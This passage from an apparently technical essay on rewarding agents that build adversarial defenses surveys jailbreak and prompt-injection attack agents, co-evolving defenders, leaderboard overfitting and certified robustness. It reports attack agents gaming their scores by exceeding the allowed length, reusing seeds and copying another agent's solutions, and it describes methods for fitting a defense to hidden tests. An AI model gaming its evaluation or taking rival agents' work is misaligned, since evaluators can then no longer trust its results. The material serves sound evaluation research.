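| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 40 new harmful requests | 47.5% | 80% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 50 new instructions | 82% | 100% |

A second, independent run against the safeguard model reached 75%, so the first figure was not a fluke. The Meta-SecAlign result is more surprising, because the agents had developed their methods on three unrelated models, using the artificial task of making a model produce random text. A builder rewarded for resisting the best existing method would have received 0.18 for Meta-SecAlign, and the agents' methods reduce that reward to zero.

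These attackers had full access to the models' gradients, and neither target masked them. The experiments therefore don't show whether current agents can diagnose and undo masking, which is a different skill from improving an optimizer. Most of the agents' progress came from combining and tuning known methods, and they did far worse without the library of 33. So an evaluator who expects masking should probably supply working code for the known remedies, such as BPDA and averaging over random draws.

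Panfilov and colleagues argue that defenses should at minimum be tested against agent-written attacks, and that a defense which cannot survive them has no credible claim to robustness. They also caught their attack agents gaming the score. Late in one run, after it stopped finding real improvements, Claude Opus 4.6 began using longer attack texts than the rules allowed, searching over random seeds, and starting each attempt from its previous best result. Its score on the practice request improved dramatically, but the changes didn't help on new requests. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that worked even on new random targets, but against Meta-SecAlign the shortcut did worse than the existing methods after ordinary tuning. In another run, GPT-5.5 noticed that a Claude agent was using the same computers, looked at its solutions and tried to build on them.

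An attacker that games its own score can make the builder's reward too low or too high. If the attacker breaks the limits of the threat model, it penalizes sound defenses. If it optimizes a proxy for success, its attacks are weaker than they look, and the builder is again rewarded for gradient masking. The evaluator should count only valid successes against the submitted defense and keep the builder and the attacker on separate machines.

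The attacker's success rate during practice is also a poor measure of its strength. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that writes down why it expects each attack to work, tests these explanations, and keeps those it confirms repeatedly. Given one attempt at each new task, it succeeded on 47.0% of them, compared with 32.8% for the best rival search, and needed fewer practice queries. When they removed the component that audits the explanations, success during practice in one setting fell only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but success on new tasks fell by 17.8 percentage points.

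They also used the explanations to patch the assistants they had attacked, which lowered the attack success rate on one benchmark by 41 percentage points, to about 35%. But they measured this by replaying the earlier attacks, without letting the attacker adapt to the patches.

### Choosing the attacker's budget

A reward of this kind is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the reward were one minus the attack success rate, the same model would earn 0.95, 0.66 or 0.37, depending on how many attempts the evaluator allowed.

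If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The measured rate of 63% means that some cases are much harder than others, or that repeated attempts fail for the same reasons. A bigger attack budget can therefore separate defenses that only delay an attacker from those that stop one, because it doesn't push every defense's robustness toward zero.

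The value of delaying an attack depends on how many attempts a real attacker would get, so the evaluator should base the attack budget on the threat model. If the threat model sets no limit, the evaluator can raise the budget until the success rate stops rising.

The unit used to measure the attacker's budget also matters. Panfilov and colleagues gave each attack a fixed amount of computation, which is a fair way to compare attack algorithms on one model. In a builder's reward, this limit would create a loophole, since a defense that uses ten times as much computation per query leaves the attacker a tenth of the queries. Measuring the budget in queries closes the loophole, but the evaluator then has to supply the extra computation a slow defense needs.

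### Attackers and defenders that learn together

An attacker that starts afresh with each submission loses what it learned from the last one. In co-evolution, the attacker and the defender take turns, and both keep what they learn. This resembles adversarial training with PGD, except that the attacker also improves.

Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, applied it to prompt injection. A search program, using the language model GLM-5.2 to write injections, looks for ones that the current defender obeys, and the defender then trains on its failures. They ran this for ten rounds and then froze one side at a time:

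| Who learns | Attack success at the start | Attack success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 29.4% | 3.2% |
| Defender only, against stored attacks | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| Attacker only | 27.3% | 66.2% |

After three rounds, the success rate of the stored attacks had fallen to 4.5% against the defender trained on them. A score based on those attacks would have ranked this defender above the co-evolved one. In the main test on the AgentDojo benchmark, however, attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time against the defender trained on stored attacks and 4.2% of the time against the co-evolved one.

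Three other systems from 2026 use parts of the same idea without changing any weights. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) turns each successful attack into a written security policy that the assistant consults later. In HARD, Ruan and colleagues had language models rewrite an assistant's run-time defenses based on failures on a fixed collection of attacks, so only the defender adapts. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) is an arena where any attacker can face any defender, and both may receive hints between rounds.

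A low success rate inside such a loop could just mean that the attacker is weak. The more informative test uses an attacker that played no part in building the defense:

| System | Attacker from outside the loop | ASR with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| CODEL | AutoDojo and ASPI, which adapt to the defense | 8.1% and 12.4% (best rival defense: 18.9% and 17.5%) |
| Self-Evolving Defense | AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, but the defense learned from them during the test | 17.8% and 7.8% (no defense: 98% and 50%) |
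| HARD | One attacker that refines its request, one that spreads it over several turns | 26.5% and 12.1% (no defense: 36.1% and 30.9%) |
| ACEA | Another team's attacker, in two short runs with no record of whether hints were on | 0 of 6 attacks on one defense, 23 of 26 on another |

CODEL has the best evidence, but that evidence has limits. AutoDojo and ASPI both build on AgentDojo, which also supplied the training tasks. The outside test compares CODEL with other teams' defenses, not with the same model trained on stored attacks, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of co-evolution. AutoDojo may also be a weak attacker. *APEX* (2026), which describes another defense for assistants, reports that with a different model AutoDojo did little better than AgentDojo's original attacks.

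The attackers in Le and colleagues' test came from other research groups, but the defense began with an empty memory and wrote new policies as the attacks arrived. The low rates therefore measure how fast it learns from a given attacker. In a separate experiment, Le and colleagues stopped all learning after 100 harmful requests and let X-Teaming continue. Its cumulative success rate was 13.4%, compared with 23.4% without a defense and 9.4% with continued learning. Much of the protection carried over to new requests, though these came from the same attacker.

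Adding a part to HARD's defense may have weakened it against the multi-turn attacker. The attacker succeeded 4.8% of the time against a version that evolved only its written policy, and 12.1% of the time against the full version, which also had rules for blocking actions. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the rules caught the obvious attacks, leaving the policy less to learn from. The two rates are consistent with 4 and 10 successes in 83 scenarios, so chance could explain much of the difference.

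All four systems defend language-model assistants against text. None of them tests whether co-evolution removes gradient masking.

### How a learning pair can go wrong

Co-evolution can cycle without making the defender more robust overall. Suppose there are two styles of attack, and the defender can resist only the one it trained on last. The attacker succeeds 90% of the time with the first style until the defender trains against it, which cuts the rate to 5%. The attacker then switches to the second style and succeeds 90% of the time again. When the defender trains against that style, it forgets the first. If the reward is measured just after the defender trains, the defender earns credit for an 85-point drop in every round, even though the attacker's next switch always brings the rate back to 90%. Measuring the reward after the attacker responds would avoid this. Keeping all earlier attackers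 and scoring the defender against whichever is most successful would force it to handle both styles at once.

The falling curve in Yang and colleagues' main run can't rule out that the defender forgets earlier attacks, because each point measures only the current attacker against the current defender. The search keeps records from earlier rounds and steers away from attacks the defender has learned to reject. If the defender later stopped rejecting one, the search would return to it only through the part of its formula that favors less-explored options.

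A defender can also overfit to the attacker it trains with, just as it can to a fixed list of prompts. CODEL's own attacker ended at 3.2%, while outside attackers reached 8.1% and 12.4%. The tests differ in other ways, so this gap is only a rough measure of overfitting, but it is far smaller than the gaps of 90 points or more that Nasr and colleagues found in defenses tested on stored prompts.

The third danger is collusion, which is easiest when one model is both attacker and defender. If the two roles have exactly opposite rewards, neither gains by helping the other. But training usually adds other terms, such as a bonus for varied or well-formed attacks, and the model can then do well in both roles by writing attacks that look impressive but that it can stop. For example, the attacker might always use a certain phrase, and the defender might block that phrase. The model doesn't have to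 plan this, because training reinforces whatever raises the total reward.

Shen and colleagues cite Self-RedTeam as a system that uses one model in both roles, and MAGIC as one that separates them because the two objectives interfere with each other. CODEL also uses separate models. The evidence that collusion happens in practice is weaker than the evidence for fitting to a partner, but separation has little downside. Separate models may still share blind spots. In Panfilov and colleagues' experiments, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 independently produced the same attack idea.

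An adaptive attacker can also push a defense to become less useful, because refusing more is an easy way to respond to a stronger attack. *APEX* describes a commercial defense, StackOne, that rejected more of the assistant's actions under adaptive attack and lowered its ASR largely by sacrificing ordinary work. Yang and colleagues therefore give their defender a separate reward for progress on the user's task. Without that reward, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 83.1% to 49.2%, and the ASR rose from 4.2% to 11.9%.

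### Cost and noise

Carlini and colleagues' agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense and took roughly 20 to 45 minutes each on one GPU. At those prices, attacking all 453 methods that Chen and colleagues scored in their single-benchmark jailbreak experiment would cost at most about $1,700, but the attackers would be agents from early 2025.

Stronger attacks take a lot of computation. Panfilov and colleagues allowed 10¹⁸ operations for each attack on the 70-billion-parameter model. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 42 minutes per attack, or 35 hours for all 50 test instructions. At that rate, 453 submissions would take almost 16,000 GPU-hours, not counting the agent's own work on the algorithm.

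A developer could screen submissions with an attack suite that takes little compute, then run the adaptive attacker, which takes more, only on the finalists. The screening should only reject defenses, never add to the reward. If masked defenses do best in the screening, the finalists may all be masked, leaving the project with nothing worth deploying. Choosing finalists at random from the defenses that pass, instead of taking only the top scorers, would reduce this risk.

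Attackers that search or improvise also give noisy scores. Shen and colleagues ran the same attacker, defense and target three times, for thirty rounds each, and measured success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%. If each round independently had a 13% chance of success, the average of the three runs, a run of thirty would have no successes only about 1.4% of the time. The rounds in a run probably depend on one another, perhaps because the attacker carries its strategy between rounds, so thirty rounds give less information than thirty independent trials.

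The target model's own refusals can also make a defense look effective. In another of their runs, the target refused all thirty attacks unaided, so a defense that blocked nothing had a perfect record. Subtracting the undefended model's ASR would show that this defense contributed nothing. But the subtraction can't help a developer choose between defenses, because every defense gets the same score on a target that refuses everything.

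An agent that keeps its best result can be rewarded for noise. Suppose it submits 453 defenses that all have a true ASR of 20%, and the evaluator makes thirty independent attempts on each. With 99% probability, at least one defense will show an ASR of 3.3% or less. More attempts reduce the noise, but slowly. Comparing two defenses with rates near 40% takes about 4,800 attempts on each to get a standard error of one point on the difference. It takes less computation to attack the winner again and base the reward only on the second result. This corrects for luck, but an attacker that doesn't know how to undo a mask will fail the second time too.

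## Secret held-out attacks and what repeated scoring reveals

Running an adaptive attacker on every submission takes a lot of computation. A developer can avoid most of that computation by using a fixed suite of attacks and hiding some of them from the agent. The agent builds its defense against the visible attacks and sends it to a separate evaluator, which returns only a score on the hidden ones.

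This design can fail in two ways. Every score gives the agent a little information about the hidden attacks, so an agent that submits often enough can fit its defense to attacks it has never seen. Even without this leakage, if the hidden attacks are much like the visible ones, a filter fitted to the visible ones will pass.

Let *H* be the hidden attacks and *P* the population they came from, and write ASR_H and ASR_P for the average success rates over each. With ASR_T, as before, for the success rate of the best attack, the gap splits in two:

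$$\mathrm{ASR}_T-\mathrm{ASR}_H=\underbrace{(\mathrm{ASR}_P-\mathrm{ASR}_H)}_{\text{leakage and luck}}+\underbrace{(\mathrm{ASR}_T-\mathrm{ASR}_P)}_{\text{resemblance}}$$

Suppose a filter lets through 5% of the hidden attacks and 8% of new attacks from the same source, while the best attack succeeds 90% of the time. Leakage and luck, which most of the theory is about, account for 3 points of the 85-point gap, and resemblance accounts for the other 82.

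### The best of 150 submissions

As with a noisy attacker, picking the best of many scores favors lucky results, even if the agent ignores its scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their agents' top score, the best of about 150 methods.

With 200 hidden attacks and a true ASR of 50%, one measurement has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The lowest of 150 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.65 standard deviations below the mean, so the best-scoring of 150 equally good defenses will show an ASR of about 41%, which is 9 points below its true rate. The bias is smaller if the defenses mostly block the same attacks, because their scores are then correlated. A correlation of 0.75 would halve it.

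Limiting the agent to ten submissions would still leave a bias of about 5 points. Allowing all 150 submissions but using 5,000 hidden attacks would reduce the bias to about 2 points.

### How an agent can do better than luck

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies contests on the website Kaggle, where participants submit predicted labels for a test set and see their score on a public leaderboard. It describes an attack that a participant can carry out without knowing anything about the subject. The participant submits *k* random lists of labels, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote on each label. Each list that beats 50% agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With *n* hidden labels, the final list scores above its true accuracy by roughly √(*k*/*n*). Picking the single best list gains only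 about √((log *k*)/*n*).

An agent could do the same with prompts it can't read. Suppose the hidden set contains 100 attacks and 100 harmless prompts, and the score is the share that a filter sorts correctly. The agent submits filters that block or pass each prompt according to a scrambled numerical code computed from its text. Every such filter is right half the time on new prompts, but the scores on the hidden set can be much higher:

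| Random filters submitted | Best single filter | Majority vote of those at or above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 55% | about 55% |
| 150 | about 59% | about 68% |
| 1,500 | about 62% | about 93% |

An honest agent would not submit random filters, but it might well introduce some of the same bias by combining its best-scoring filters, a standard way to improve a classifier.

Rounding the scores is a weak remedy. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works if the organizer rounds to multiples of 1/√*n*, which is 7 points for 200 prompts. Rounding more coarsely would hide most real improvements, and an agent whose score is just below a rounding boundary could still detect a single additional blocked attack.

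### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's alternative is to announce a score only when it clearly beats the best one so far:

1. The evaluator starts with the worst possible score as the current best.
2. It measures the new submission's error on the hidden set without announcing it.
3. If the error is lower than the current best by more than a margin η, the evaluator rounds it to the nearest multiple of η, announces it and stores it as the new best.
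4. Otherwise, it announces the old best again.

A submission that fails to beat the record reveals only that it failed. Since the error lies between 0 and 1, it can fall by η only about 1/η times, which limits how many different sequences of answers an agent could ever receive. Blum and Hardt count these sequences and show that, with a suitable η, the announced best score is off by at most an amount of order

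$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

They also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log *k*/*n*). The bound now depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm, so an agent can submit very often without changing it much.

But the guarantee is useless for small suites. With 150 submissions, 95% confidence and the best choice of η, their full formula allows an error of nearly 60 percentage points for 200 hidden attacks and about 15 points for 10,000.

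The Ladder does much better in practice than this worst case. One version has no preset margin and instead requires a submission to beat the record by one standard error of the difference between the two, which random submissions rarely do. Even if any improvement counted, only about six of 150 random submissions would be expected to set a record, so the agent has few lucky filters to combine. In an experiment with 4,000 hidden labels, the standard-error version kept the bias within what luck alone would explain, while the ordinary leaderboard became less accurate with every batch of submissions.

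A longer attack does defeat the Ladder. In *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) simulated 1,000 variables unrelated to the outcome to be predicted. Their attacker submitted a model for each variable, noted which one set the last record, and then tried adding each remaining variable to it. After ten rounds, or almost 10,000 submissions, the Ladder reported an error of about 0.4 for a model whose true error was about 1. An agent that extends a filter one phrase at a time and keeps whatever sets a record follows the same procedure. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest reporting an average over random resamples of the hidden data, which makes small gains harder to detect.

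Teams of agents weaken the Ladder further. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of hidden data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. Five agents that share a forum amount to one participant with five accounts, so the evaluator should keep one record for the whole team.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, take a different approach, which uses the visible data as well. Let *v* be a defense's score on the visible attacks, *h* its score on the hidden ones and *c* a threshold such as 0.04. The evaluator answers

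$$\begin{cases} v & \text{if } |h-v| \le c+\text{noise}\\[2pt] h+\text{noise} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In this algorithm, called Thresholdout, each noisy score from the hidden attacks uses up one unit of a budget, and the evaluator stops answering when the budget runs out. If a defense has an attack success rate (ASR) of 5% on the visible attacks and 7% on the hidden ones, the agent gets back the 5% it already knew. If the hidden ASR is 40%, the agent learns that it is roughly 40% and uses up one unit. The noise keeps the agent from working out how its defense did on any one hidden attack. This technique comes from differential privacy, a theory of publishing statistics without exposing any single record.

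Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 10,000 visible and 10,000 hidden items with random labels, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. Their simulated analyst built a classifier from the 500 variables that seemed most closely related to the labels in both sets. When the hidden set was used in the ordinary way, the classifier's measured accuracy on it was over 63%. With Thresholdout, the analyst did not overfit, and the reported accuracy was close to the true 50%.

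In theory, the number of submissions can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, provided that few of them overfit the visible data. But the constants in the proof are so large that 150 submissions, with a budget of ten and an error of at most 10 points at 95% confidence, would require about 14 million hidden attacks. Dwork and colleagues say the proof's settings are not meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in their experiment.

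### What the guarantees assume

Both methods assume that the hidden items are independent draws from one distribution, and guarantee only that the score will hold for new draws from that distribution. The attacks in a suite may not be independent. If a developer wrote 200 prompts from ten templates, the prompts may contain little more information than ten independent ones.

The bigger problem is that an attacker doesn't draw attacks at random. Suppose 1% of the attacks in a population get past a defense. Thresholdout might estimate this 1% perfectly, but an attacker who finds one of those attacks can use it every time. In the equation above, these methods control ASR_P − ASR_H but not ASR_T − ASR_P.

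The agent must also have no other source of information about the hidden items. That is doubtful if the items come from a public benchmark, since the model behind the agent may have seen them in training.

### How much reuse hurts in practice

Reusing a test set usually does less damage than the worst case suggests. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had been reusing for almost a decade. Classifiers were less accurate on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed, and each percentage point gained on the old test sets corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new ones. If researchers had mainly been fitting the old test sets, the gains would have been smaller on the new ones. Accuracy probably fell because the new images were slightly harder.

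*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared public and final scores in 120 Kaggle competitions and found differences that were typically below one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions are more relevant to attack suites. One competition had a public test set of only 90 items, and another had about 4,000 recordings from just seven people.

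The organizers of ARC Prize, a contest based on puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI systems, faced a similar problem. By 2024 they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, which *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) calls a significant risk of overfitting. They have since used one set of 120 tasks for scores during the contest and another set of 120 for the final result (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The first set has some risk of leaking because the organizers have sent those tasks to commercial AI services. Hidden attacks could leak the same way if the defended model runs on another company's servers.

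The most direct evidence about agents comes from Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They had Claude agents improve models on eight ordinary machine-learning tasks, with up to several hundred submissions each. Scores on the reused data stayed close to scores on untouched data throughout. The agents did just as well when the evaluator told them only whether each submission had beaten the record.

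This one-bit version of the Ladder has a simpler guarantee. If the agent may submit *k* times, the *j*-th record can come with only so many different histories, and the error of its score is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}},\qquad N_j=\binom{k-1}{j-1}$$

where δ_j is the accepted chance of failure for that record. For 50 submissions, seven records and 5,000 hidden items, Bertran and colleagues calculate an error of at most 2.4 points at the first record and 4.7 at the seventh, with 95% confidence overall. With 200 hidden attacks, the same formula gives 12 and 23 points.

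The results changed when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the hidden data and told them to maximize the score by any means. On several tasks they also made overfitting easier, for example by adding wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the agents' scores on that data were more than 10% better than on untouched data. To detect this, the researchers had a second agent rebuild each model from a description of at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words). It could not match any of the 38 overfitted models, but it matched 58 of the other 64.

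A developer could use this test on defenses, because a list of 500 blocked phrases doesn't fit into 128 tokens. But the test would not catch gradient masking, because a defense that masks gradients can be as short as "compress each picture as a JPEG", which takes fewer than ten tokens.

Other recent work is less reassuring. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) reports that in automated research loops, gains on the loop's own metric increasingly exceeded gains on independent tests. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) warns that agents can overfit to the feedback they receive. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents that wrote software for recordings of Quran recitation stopped memorizing answers once they were told, in a single paragraph, that a held-out test existed. This precaution takes very little effort, but it works only against an agent that would otherwise memorize.

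Bertran and colleagues' hidden sets had at least 5,000 items, drawn from the same source as the training data. Attack suites are often much smaller. They are also easier to overfit because an attack either succeeds or fails, and *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) shows that a participant can overfit more when each item has two possible answers than when it has many.

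### Hidden attacks from a familiar source

Two studies of prompt-attack detectors measured how much a hidden test overstates performance when its items resemble the training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 harmless and malicious prompts from 18 datasets and trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal values. The classifiers had an AUC (the probability of rating a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt) of 0.997 on hidden prompts from datasets they had trained on. When Fomin left out one whole dataset at a time and tested on that, AUC fell to 0.912, which means the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.3% to 8.8%.

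The classifiers had partly learned to recognize where a prompt came from. Another classifier could identify the source dataset 96.6% of the time, and many datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so recognizing one of those datasets was enough to label the prompt correctly. Standard methods for reducing this dependence on the source did not close the gap.

Akhi (2026) withheld types of attack instead of datasets in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*. The detector classified every prompt correctly in a random held-out sample, but 70% of those prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. Its accuracy was 75.5% on a test that included three types of attack missing from its training (encoded text, instructions split into pieces, and other languages). Labeling every prompt an attack would have given 66% accuracy on that test. The detector found only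 18% of the encoded attacks.

Adding 24 examples of encoded and split attacks to the training data raised accuracy on one part of the test from 66.7% to 96.5%. A developer can therefore use a withheld attack type only a few times. Once the agent learns or guesses the type, it needs very few examples to pass, and the score is again a poor measure of performance on types it hasn't seen.

A defense can also pass a test on unfamiliar attack types without being robust. An existing detector, ProtectAI v2, scored 93.6% on Akhi's test without training on that dataset, but a Protect AI filter was among the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke. Wen and colleagues found that their agents' shortcuts also passed a test on harder problems from another source, and they recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

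A hidden suite that resembles the visible one is especially bad at detecting gradient masking. If both use PGD and differ only in step size, a rounding step defeats both, and keeping the second suite secret achieves nothing. A hidden attack that works differently, such as a random search, would expose the rounding. But the agent would see a low score and could try other changes until it rose, so even that attack works best in a test the agent takes only once.

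### What each rule does to the payoff

The filter in the opening example earned a reward of 0.95 on the hidden attacks. Preventing all leakage and luck would lower this to 0.92. If the developer instead took the hidden attacks from other sources, and the filter let through 60% of those, the reward would be 0.40. The table shows how common rules affect two kinds of filter:

| Rule | Filter built from leaked scores | Filter fitted to the suite's style |
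|---|---|---|
| Coarse or one-bit scores | Takes more submissions to build | Still pays |
| Few submissions | Pays less | Still pays |
| Fresh attacks for every submission | Hardly pays | Pays if the source is the same |
| Final audit on new attacks | Doesn't pay | Pays if the source is the same |
| Isolation of the hidden data | Still possible, but the agent can't copy the attacks | Still pays |
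| Whole sources or types withheld | Still possible through repeated scores | Pays much less |

Capping submissions is the bluntest of these rules. A cap of about ten submissions suppressed hacking by Wen and colleagues' agents, but a cap that tight leaves little room for hill-climbing. One-bit scores look better, since Bertran and colleagues' agents did no worse with them. However, nobody appears to have tried them on agents that build defenses, where progress may come in smaller steps.

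Using fresh attacks for every submission prevents the agent from accumulating information, but the best score out of 150 submissions will still be partly luck. It also requires 30,000 attacks instead of 200. A developer would probably have a language model write them, and attacks from one model tend to share a style.

A final audit removes the bias from luck as well, provided that nobody uses the result to choose between defenses. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) follows this rule by letting the agent search freely, freezing its choices and evaluating them once. With 200 new attacks and a true ASR near 50%, the audit has a standard error of 3.5 points and no bias. The rule is easy to break by accident. The remedy proposed in *Beneath the Diff* uses an audit score to decide which changes to keep, so its designers needed further test sets that no part of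 the system could access.

The safest way to isolate the hidden attacks is to write them after the agent has finished, because attacks that don't exist yet can't leak. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes a forecasting project that assembled its final test data only once the search was over. Unlike new attacks, those figures already existed elsewhere, so an agent with internet access could have downloaded them, and the paper recommends cutting off that access.

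An audit also stops being final if the developer uses its result to train the agent. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 projects, audits each winning defense with the same 200 hidden attacks and uses the scores as rewards. The agent's weights can then retain information about those attacks from all 1,000 scores, even if every project starts with an empty memory. Each project would need its own attacks, preferably of types that earlier audits didn't use.

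## Certified robustness bounds as a reward

Even fresh hidden attacks are only a sample, and a defense may fail against one that nobody thought to include. A certified bound instead covers every attack within a stated threat model. It is a mathematical guarantee that none of them changes the model's output, or that at most a stated share succeed. For image classifiers, the usual score is certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and for which a program called a verifier has proved that no allowed change alters the label.

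### Why hiding gradients earns nothing

Let *C* be a classifier's certified accuracy, *A*_S its robust accuracy under a fixed attack suite, and *A*_T its robust accuracy under the best attacks the threat model allows. If the verifier makes no mistakes,

$$C \;\le\; A_T \;\le\; A_S$$

Unlike the score on a fixed attack suite, a sound bound can't overstate robustness. An agent rewarded for *C* can raise it by making the classifier more robust or by making its existing robustness easier to prove. The second approach may waste effort, but it can't raise the score above the true robustness.

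Masking doesn't help because the verifier checks the whole allowed range of inputs rather than searching for an attack. On the classifier that rounds its input to the nearest 0.02, PGD got stuck at 0.54. A verifier would round both ends of the allowed range, 0.48 to 0.60, which leaves them unchanged. That range includes values with the wrong label, so the verifier would issue no certificate.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a real network. PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts found no allowed change that made the network misread a handwritten 8, but an exhaustive search found one that made it read the 8 as a 2.

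### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation carries ranges of values through a network, layer by layer. Each range has a midpoint μ and a half-width *r*. A layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix *W* and adds *b* produces

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |*W*| is the matrix with every minus sign removed. The next step is usually a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the verifier applies it to both ends of each range.

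An example network has two inputs, *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.4. Its first layer computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ and applies a ReLU to each. The second layer adds the two results and subtracts 0.7 to give the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the other class's score. The label is safe if the margin stays above zero.

| | Inputs may change by 0.1 | Inputs may change by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
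| *x*₁ | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| *x*₂ | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| *x*₁ − *x*₂ after the ReLU | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.6 |
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ after the ReLU | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Margin | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.1 to 1.3 |

With changes of up to 0.1, the margin is always positive, so the verifier issues a certificate. It can't issue one for changes of up to 0.2, although the network is robust there too, with a true lowest margin of 0.1. This is because the method combined the lowest value of the difference (0) with the lowest value of the sum (0.6), and no single input produces both. Rescaling the final layer, which defeated some gradient attacks, would turn the range into −100 to 1,300. The lower bound would still be negative, so the verifier still couldn't issue a certificate.

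In a deep network this slack builds up at every layer. Mucsányi and colleagues warn that a bound computed after ordinary training can be arbitrarily loose. The remedy is to train the network on the bound itself. Gowal and colleagues did this by starting with an allowed change of zero and slowly increasing it, and found that the networks adapted until even this crude bound became tight. Computing the bound takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

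Networks trained this way are often easy to verify only with the method used in training. To make their comparison fair, Gowal and colleagues verified the final networks with an exact solver. They gave it ten minutes per image before falling back on a looser method, and counted every unproved image as a failure. A reward must also count unproved images as failures, or an agent could gain by building networks that the verifier can't finish checking.

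### Randomized smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier around any existing one. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of the picture, runs the original classifier on each copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

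If the most common class has probability *p* under the noise, and *p* is above one half, no change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. The length of a change is its ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. For σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.32. An attacker could use up this radius by changing one value by 82 levels out of 255, or 100 values by 8 levels each.

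The proof shows that, of all classifiers that give the top class a probability of *p* at the original picture, the one an attacker could hurt most with a change of length *d* has a flat boundary at a right angle to the change. For that classifier, the probability of the top class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ), so for any other classifier with the same *p* it stays at or above that value. In the example, a change of length 0.16 lowers the worst-case probability from 90% to 74%, and a change of length 0.32 lowers it to 50%.

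Nobody can compute *p* exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 new ones to count how often it appears. From this count they calculate a lower bound on *p* with 99.9% confidence and put it into the formula. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses the same confidence level with 10,000 copies. If 9,000 of those return the top class, the lower bound is about 0.89 and the certified radius is 0.31. If 90 out of 100 copies returned it, the radius would be 0.19.

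The certificate can therefore be wrong, but rarely. On 10,000 test pictures, an evaluator should expect at most ten false certificates, or 0.1 percentage points of certified accuracy. The chance that any of 150 submissions gets more than 25 false certificates is below 0.3%, so an agent has little to gain from them by resubmitting the same model.

**Why this randomness is sound.** A defense that resizes pictures at random looks robust when an attack can't find a useful average gradient, but expectation over transformation often lets the attack find one. Cohen and colleagues' certificate involves no attack. The evaluator measures how often the classifier gives the same answer on noisy copies of the original picture, and the theorem covers every picture within the radius, even if the attacker knows the noise distribution. It holds for any original classifier, including one with masked gradients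 or its own randomness.

So a component can also be useless in one defense and valuable in another. Some purification defenses looked robust only because they disrupted gradients. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues applied a similar generative model after the noise-adding step of randomized smoothing to help the classifier recognize the noisy images. They certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5.

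An attacker near the edge of the radius can still make Cohen and colleagues' prediction program abstain by pushing the vote close to a tie. An evaluator should count abstentions as errors unless the deployed system can handle them safely.

### What an agent could still exploit

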